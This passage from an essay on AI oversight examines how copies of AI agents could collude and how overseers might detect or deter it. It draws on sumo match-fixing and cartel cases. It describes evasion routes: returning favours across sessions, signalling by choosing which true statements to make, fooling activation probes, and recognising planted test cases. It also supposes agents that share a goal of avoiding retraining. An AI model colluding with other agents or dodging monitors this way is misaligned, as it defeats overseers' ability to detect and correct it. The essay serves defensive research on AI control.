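A test for payback will miss favours that colluders return somewhere else, such as with the cash payments rumoured in sumo. AI agents might return a favour in a different task, so an overseer watching only one task would see half the exchange. Ghanem argues that current methods largely miss coordination spread over several sessions, because they start each session with no record of the last. Linking each agent's records across tasks and sessions would help, if agents have stable identities.

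Codes carried by a message's meaning are also hard to detect. The partner-outsider test can reveal a code that depends on exact wording. Ghanem thinks the hardest case is an agent that signals by choosing which true statements to make, because the statements themselves contain nothing unusual.

Some collusion needs no messages. Chassang and Ortner give the example of common ownership, in which the same large investors own shares in competing companies. The managers then have less reason to compete, even if they never speak. Copies of one AI model could also have less reason to compete if they share a goal. If every copy holds back against every other, comparing how a copy treats different copies will show no favouritism, so the overseer will need an unrelated model for comparison.

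Probes that read a model's internal activations can also miss collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found that an activation probe caught 87% of collusion attempts normally, 71% when agents knew that a monitor was watching, and 55% when colluders were also told to evade it. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss.

### Changing the stakes and the pairings

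Overseers can also make collusion less attractive. Wrestlers could strike deals because the same win was worth 11 ranking places to one man and three to the other. If a win is worth the same to both sides, no payment would satisfy both buyer and seller. An operator could therefore replace a sharp pass mark with gradual consequences, such as varying the amount of retraining with the score.

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model, the company could draw the pass mark at random from 20 neighbouring values after the contests are over. One extra win would then change the chance of passing by at most 5 percentage points. None of the sources cited here tests this idea on AI agents. Economists disagree about whether sumo rigging declined after 2000 because the eighth win had become less valuable.

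Removing thresholds also makes the remaining collusion harder to find. Agents that share some other goal, such as avoiding any retraining, would have no reason to concentrate their favours in a few important contests. The overseer would then have to search all the contests, where the square-root limit lets colluders hide the most favours. One compromise is to keep stakes equal across contests in normal use and create high-stakes contests only in tests.

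Random pairing makes it harder to return a favour. In a pool of 20 agents, an agent has a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5%, of facing the same opponent twice in a row. Sumo trainees, who were unlikely to meet the same opponent in the next tournament, showed no sign of rigging. Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents temporary names and regularly bringing in new agents that haven't learned the others' habits.

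Random pairing leaves the overseer with less data on each pair. If 20 agents play 19,000 contests in random pairs, each of the 190 pairs meets only about 100 times. That is enough to detect an excess win rate of about 14 percentage points, but not one of 5. The overseer must also keep a private record of who met whom. Temporary names may not work if agents recognise one another's writing, and they don't stop an agent from being lenient towards everyone.

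Withholding results from the agents could help too. A bidding ring uses published bids to check that nobody has cheated on the deal. The law often requires governments to publish bids, but a company doesn't have to tell a debater how its partner behaved in other debates. The company can't hide everything, because debaters have to read each other's arguments to answer them. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication can also hinder useful cooperation.

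### Secret tests and different models

Colluders can hide much less cheating in planted cases than in ordinary contests if honest agents rarely miss the planted violations. If honest monitors miss 1% of them, they will miss about 100 in 10,000 cases, give or take 10. A colluding monitor could then deliberately overlook only about 14 before producing one unit of evidence, compared with 141 rigged results in evenly matched contests. If honest monitors never miss a particular violation, a single miss exposes the colluder.

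This works only if agents can't tell planted cases from real ones. Chassang and Ortner point to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. A monitor that recognises planted violations could report all of them and still overlook the real ones. The overseer can make planted violations more realistic by copying them from past incidents, but then someone has to keep track of every planted security hole and remove it before the code goes into use.

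Overseers should also make their choice of what to check unpredictable. Ker describes a contest in which one side decides how to spread a hidden message over many files and the other decides how to combine the evidence from them. Neither side in this contest has a fixed strategy that is always best. Idowu and colleagues recommend some random audits in addition to those triggered by a suspicious result.

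Two agents are less likely to independently settle on the same way to collude if their models have different origins. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which collusion among language-model agents declined as the number of agents and the variety of their algorithms increased. But with different models, the overseer loses the known 50% baseline and the even match that copies of the same model provide. A company that uses another developer's model as a monitor may also have to show that model confidential work.

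### Rewards for reporting a partner

Competition authorities get much of their evidence from cartel members who confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose similar rewards for AI agents, with the largest going to the first agent that reports.

In 2023, Banerjee proposed a rule for pricing software that addresses retaliation against sellers who undercut a collusive price. The first seller to do so receives a revenue guarantee, which pays out only if the others cut their own prices to punish it. In theory, every seller then wants to be first, so prices fall at once and nobody has to pay the guarantee.

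Rewards can encourage false accusations. Suppose a confirmed report earns *R* and a false one costs *L*, and the agent thinks its partner is colluding with probability *p*. It gains from reporting if *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or:

*p* > *L*/(*R* + *L*)

If the penalty for a false report is nine times the reward for a correct one, only an agent that is more than 90% sure has a reason to report. Raising the penalty reduces false reports but also deters honest agents that have good but incomplete evidence.

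The rule also depends on the overseer's ability to check reports, and colluders can make an honest rival fail some tests. Ortner and colleagues give an example based on Bajari and Ye's exchangeability test, which checks whether firms respond to costs in the same way. If one ring member bids higher when its costs rise and another bids lower, no outsider can resemble both, so an outsider will fail the test even if it bids honestly.

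Activation probes may also flag the wrong agent. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents an instruction to collude along with a note saying that they had decided to refuse. A previously published type of probe failed to distinguish these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). An overseer who relied on this probe to check reports of collusion could punish an agent that had refused an offer to collude and reported it.

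Agents might also exploit the rewards by taking turns to collude and report each other, a risk that Idowu and colleagues list. If the payment for reporting is too high, arranging collusion in order to report it becomes more profitable than honest work, and if it is too low, partners do better by staying silent. An agent that has learned to go easy on its partner without internally representing this as collusion would have nothing to report.
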